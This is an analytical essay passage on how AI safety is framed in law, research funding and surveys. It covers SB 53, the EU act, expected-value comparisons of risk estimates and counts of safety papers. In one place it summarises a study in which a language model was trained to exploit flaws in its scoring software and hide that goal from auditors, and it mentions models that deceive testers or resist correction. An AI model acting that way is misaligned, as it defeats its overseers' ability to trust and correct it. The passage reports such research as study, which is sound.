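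On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*, October 2026). An intelligence chief may be well placed to notice theft by foreign governments or a rival's secret project. Job losses, biased software and the concentration of power in his own government are further from his usual work.

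Someone could consistently support all of these proposals. They could also support the accord and oppose a ban, if they think the danger is careless management and not superintelligence itself. A politician who endorses "AI safety" could hold any of these views.

### Influence or coincidence

Some of the influence that people who warn of extinction have had on these laws can be traced step by step through texts and official records. Bareis and colleagues report that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly traces SB 53 back to that bill through a working group the governor set up, and describes SB 53 as much narrower. New York and Illinois then adopted California's wording.

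But we can't infer from a borrowed definition why legislators voted for SB 53. The California Legislature's analysis lists the bill's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. A legislator could have thought extinction absurd and still supported the bill for its whistleblower protections or for CalCompute. The law's findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which would be worth preventing even if nobody feared human extinction.

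The European evidence is weaker. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. This shows the warning had reached the top of the Commission, but not that it changed the act, whose definition of systemic risk doesn't mention extinction. They also point out that Yoshua Bengio chaired a working group on the code. He may well have pressed for attention to loss of control, but the Commission could have chosen him because he was one of the world's best-known AI researchers.

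Bareis and colleagues' weakest example is Washington. They suggest that ties between Vice President JD Vance and investors including Marc Andreessen helped make existential risk central to US policy. But Andreessen dismisses the case for extinction by AI as religious speculation. His ties to Vance are evidence of influence, but it would be odd to assume that he used them to promote an idea he rejects.

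Timing can mislead in the same way. The accord came three weeks after Coxon's resignation and about two months after OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack. Either event could have prompted it, or the companies could have wanted to avoid stricter rules. Early drafts and records of meetings would help distinguish these explanations. Similarly, Amodei may have taken the idea of "pacing" from the July letter, or both may have used a phrase already common in the industry.

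### When 1% and 25% justify the same policy

These laws don't require anyone to state a P(doom). Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions* shows that the EU act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, but the act doesn't set a probability of catastrophe above which a company must stop. The state laws require only that a risk be foreseeable and material.

One sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration said that governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die in the same way as to a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high".

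We can test this with the earlier rule that a measure is worth taking when r × p × L exceeds C. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk lowers a 1% risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 25% risk by 2.5 points. With a world population of 8 billion, 60% is 4.8 billion people, so the measure would save 4.8 million lives on average if the risk is 1%, and 120 million if it is 25%. The costs below are invented, and they count any kind of harm as the number of deaths that would be equally bad.

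| Cost of the measure | Worthwhile at 1%? | Worthwhile at 25%? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million lives | Yes | Yes |
| 20 million lives | No | Yes |
| 200 million lives | No | No |

The sceptic is right about the first row. Incident reports and audits are a far smaller burden than the loss of a million lives, so if they really removed a tenth of the risk, both forecasters should want them at once. The second row might be a long worldwide pause that delays new medicines. The forecasters should disagree about that, and calling both risks too high won't settle the disagreement. In the third row, both should reject the measure.

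Governments can also take one measure after another. Suppose there are five, and each removes a tenth of the remaining risk, at a loss of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 million lives respectively. A government that puts the risk at 1% should stop after the second measure, because the third would save only about 3.9 million lives and lose 10 million. A government that puts the risk at 25% should stop after the fourth.

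Side effects can make the forecasters disagree about a measure even when it costs almost nothing. Suppose that restricting powerful AI to one government project removes a tenth of the original risk but adds a 0.5-point chance of a permanent dictatorship, which both forecasters consider as bad as the outcome the project is meant to prevent. The project then reduces the total risk by 2 points if the original risk is 25%, but increases it by 0.4 points if the original risk is 1%. A sceptic may therefore take the danger of AI seriously and still be right that the project would do more harm than good.

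The framings matter here too, because each measure reduces only some kinds of risk. Suppose one forecaster's 25% consists of 5 points for engineered pandemics and 20 for gradual disempowerment, while another's 1% is entirely for engineered pandemics. If checking orders for synthetic DNA halved the risk of such a pandemic, it would remove 2.5 points for the first forecaster and 0.5 for the second. Their overall estimates differ by a factor of 25, but their estimates of the checks' benefit differ by only a factor of five. The checks would not reduce the first forecaster's 20 points for gradual disempowerment.

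## What each framing makes urgent in research

A law can require a developer to check whether its model might escape control, but researchers have to work out how. What they learn to check depends on what they think could go wrong. Suppose a hospital's AI system keeps sending patients home too early. Experts from different fields might ask different questions about it, and each could answer their own question without answering the others'. A computer scientist might ask whether training rewarded the system for emptying beds, and a security expert might ask whether someone tampered with it. An economist might ask whether the hospital could still manage without the system, and an auditor might ask which patients it harms most often.

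| Framing | What counts as a failure | What researchers measure | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | A system pursues a goal nobody meant it to have | Its behaviour and inner workings | Computer scientists |
| Misuse | A model gives someone a dangerous ability they lacked | How well it does dangerous tasks, and how well safeguards stop it | Security experts and biologists |
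| Structural risk and gradual decline | Institutions stop serving people, even if every system works | Wages, dependence on AI and the balance of power | Economists, political scientists and lawyers |
| Present harms | A system already in use hurts or wrongs somebody | Errors, and who suffers from them | Auditors and social scientists |

Researchers in different fields can look for different failures even when they study the same technical problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. Both fields study what happens when a system is given data unlike its training data. The safety papers mostly focus on whether it performs worse, while the ethics papers often focus on whether it becomes less fair. A lending program could stay 95% accurate in a new city while nearly all its mistakes fell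 on one group of applicants, which a study of fairness would detect but a study of performance might miss.

### Four studies

People who worry about misalignment want to know what goals a model has and how to correct them. D'Alessandro and Kirk‐Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review several lines of this work, including attempts to make a model's inner workings understandable (interpretability) and to find ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors (scalable oversight).

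*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of whether investigators could discover a goal that trainers had hidden in a model. The researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in the software that scored its answers, then had four teams examine the model without telling them about this. Three teams found the goal, but the fourth, which couldn't see the model's weights or training data, did not. The result is encouraging for investigators with full access, though a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

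For misuse, a model's abilities matter more than its goals. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues tested whether AI could match experts at solving practical problems in a virus laboratory. They wrote 322 questions and let virologists use the internet to answer those in their own specialities. The virologists averaged about 22%, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. The result is worrying, but answering questions about a virus is much easier than growing one. A trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without AI would be better evidence, though slower and more expensive.

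The economist Pascual Restrepo studied one step in the argument about gradual disempowerment. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), he modelled what would happen to wages and growth once computers could do all economically valuable work. In the model, labour's share of national income approaches zero as computing power grows. That supports Kulveit and colleagues' fear that people will lose their economic influence, provided computers can do all the work. The model doesn't show whether people who earn almost nothing from their labour would still control their government. Political scientists could investigate that by comparing countries that live on oil revenue to see which laws and institutions have protected their citizens.

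Researchers studying present harms can test products that people already use. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers that four popular assistants gave to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Someone will have to repeat the study because companies keep changing their products. It would be useful for someone with less at stake to do it, since broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences.

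### Where the papers are

The forum post *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* gives a rough idea of how many researchers work on each framing. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three major machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, based on their titles and abstracts, and counted 2,328 as AI safety. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come.

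The post divides the safety papers into 17 subfields. The table groups these subfields by the framing they seem closest to and leaves out two papers on the welfare of AI systems.

| Closest framing | Subfields | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Interpretability, alignment training, scalable oversight, monitoring, scheming and deception, agent foundations, control, model organisms | 1,406 | 60% |
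| Misuse | Adversarial robustness, red-teaming, safeguards, dangerous capabilities, biological risk | 841 | 36% |
| Structural risk and gradual decline | Multi-agent safety, policy and governance, strategy and forecasting | 79 | 3% |

Misalignment has the most papers only if the 657 on interpretability are counted under it. Without them, it would have 749, fewer than misuse. Counting them there is debatable, because someone who looks inside a model might be searching for a hidden goal, but might equally be searching for racial bias.

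The 3% for structural risk is also hard to interpret. Economists and political scientists mostly publish elsewhere, so a low figure at machine-learning conferences doesn't prove that they neglect AI. The post also says that its method misses preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. That may be one reason it found only nine papers on AI control and three on biological risk.

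The post puts research on fairness in a separate class, so its safety total is a poor measure of research on present harms. All 1,770 ethics papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's comparison, which covers 2018 to July 2025, came from the two main AI ethics conferences. Discrimination and exclusion were by far the most common subjects. So there is plenty of research on unfair systems, but much less on what happens when people use AI products in risky settings.

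Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for that kind of work in 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Only about 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. None covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

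These percentages are probably too low, because Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for particular words. Their medical terms are "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so a paper about patients that used none of them wouldn't have counted. But their explanation for the shortage is plausible. Companies have detailed records of how people use their products but little reason to publish bad news, and outside researchers, who have plenty of reason to look for it, rarely get the records. Strauss and colleagues propose giving academics limited samples of the data, accredited auditors more, and regulators the power to demand whatever they need.

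All such counts depend on how safety is defined. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported in 2024 that 5% of AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021 were about safety, and 1% of those by Chinese authors. The forum post's figures for 2019 to 2021 give 0.6%. The two counts cover different papers, but a narrower definition of safety in the forum post probably explains part of the difference.

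Counts of papers are also a poor guide to funding. The post found that 120 safety papers acknowledged Open Philanthropy, while 10 acknowledged the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. An acknowledgment counts the same whether the grant was $10,000 or $10 million. None of these counts divides spending by type of risk, so they can't show whether misalignment, misuse or present harms receives the most money.

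### How wide should "AI safety" be?

The definition of "AI safety" affects who gets research funding. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) describes an international meeting in May that was meant to encourage investment in AI safety research, so that the research keeps pace with what AI can do. If "AI safety" means only preventing extinction, the money will go to different people than if it also includes making cars recognise road signs in the rain.

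Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, favour the wide meaning. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers containing a term for AI, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as training or deployment. They also followed citations from 11 influential papers. Of the 2,783 papers they found, they kept 383 after removing those that weren't mainly about AI, gave no safety motive or applied only to one narrow field.

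The largest of their eight groups covered noise and outliers, such as a blurred image that a system misreads. The smallest group included papers directly about existential risk, along with work on agents that rewrite their own code or resist correction. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, says that "only a very small fraction" of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction.

The search method explains part of that result. "Robust" is a common word in statistics and engineering, so the search was bound to find many papers on those subjects. It also stopped in November 2023 and left out most preprints and the online forums where people discuss extinction at length, as the review acknowledges. The review shows that a large body of safety research has little to do with extinction, but not what share of all safety work concerns existential risk today.

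Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that treating AI safety as the prevention of existential catastrophe excludes researchers who want safe AI but approach it from other angles. They add that this framing could mislead the public about what the field does and cause people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe to resist safety measures in general.

These are reasonable worries, but counting papers can't show that the framing drove anybody away. Field's survey of 111 AI experts suggests that many who think catastrophic risks are overstated still think researchers should be concerned about them. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. But only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and researchers put off by the subject may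 have been the least likely to answer.

The argument against a wide definition is that it can hide a shortage of work on the worst outcomes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) stated that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. Safety's share of conference papers rose roughly 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, but only 34 of the forum post's 2,328 safety papers were about scheming and deception. A minister who hears only the first figure might conclude that researchers now have the problem covered. Another thousand papers on blurred images would make the field look much larger without helping anyone catch a model that deceives its testers.

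Kasirzadeh accepts that talk of extinction can usefully focus attention and funding, but thinks it does harm when it crowds out other research or erodes public trust. She also thinks visible short-term benefits would help sustain investment in existential risk research. She compares AI with aviation, where simple inspections grew into strict rules over decades of learning from failures. The comparison works well for most accidents but is less helpful for one that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

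A narrow definition can also hide shortages. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 letter in *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson observed that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current systems. Funders could avoid both problems by publishing a total for each kind of risk alongside the total for "AI safety".

### What safety leaders would fund

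In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk, surveyed its attendees. The results cover the 59 who agreed to make their answers public.

The median respondent put the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" at 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual answers ran from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so the figures cover every cause, and respondents interpreted disempowerment differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought disempowerment might not be bad in itself.

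The median respondent gave a 50% chance that, by 2033, AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Some said they would have given earlier dates if the question had left out manual work.

Respondents also rated whether people working on existential risk should put less or more into each area, from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". The highest average, +0.78, was for preventing people from using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more put into it. Work on takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, almost entirely because of respondents who expected AI of this kind after 2032.

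Respondents could choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, campaigns aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

The respondents may have given these answers because they think enough researchers already work on misalignment, not because they consider it a small danger. That would be consistent with the forum post's count of papers.

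The sample is a more serious problem. The organisers invited people who already took existential risk seriously, and one critic complained that they came largely from a single circle within the field. Several popular memos written for the summit argued for more work on the risk of people using AI to take over, and the organisers put some of these memos on the reading list. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, but didn't have full data on this.

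The same critic pointed out that the question about resources was ambiguous. Some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, while others may have wanted the whole field to grow. A score of −0.14 for misaligned AI could therefore come from people who wanted to cut that work, or from people who wanted to keep all of it but thought other areas could only grow if something was cut.
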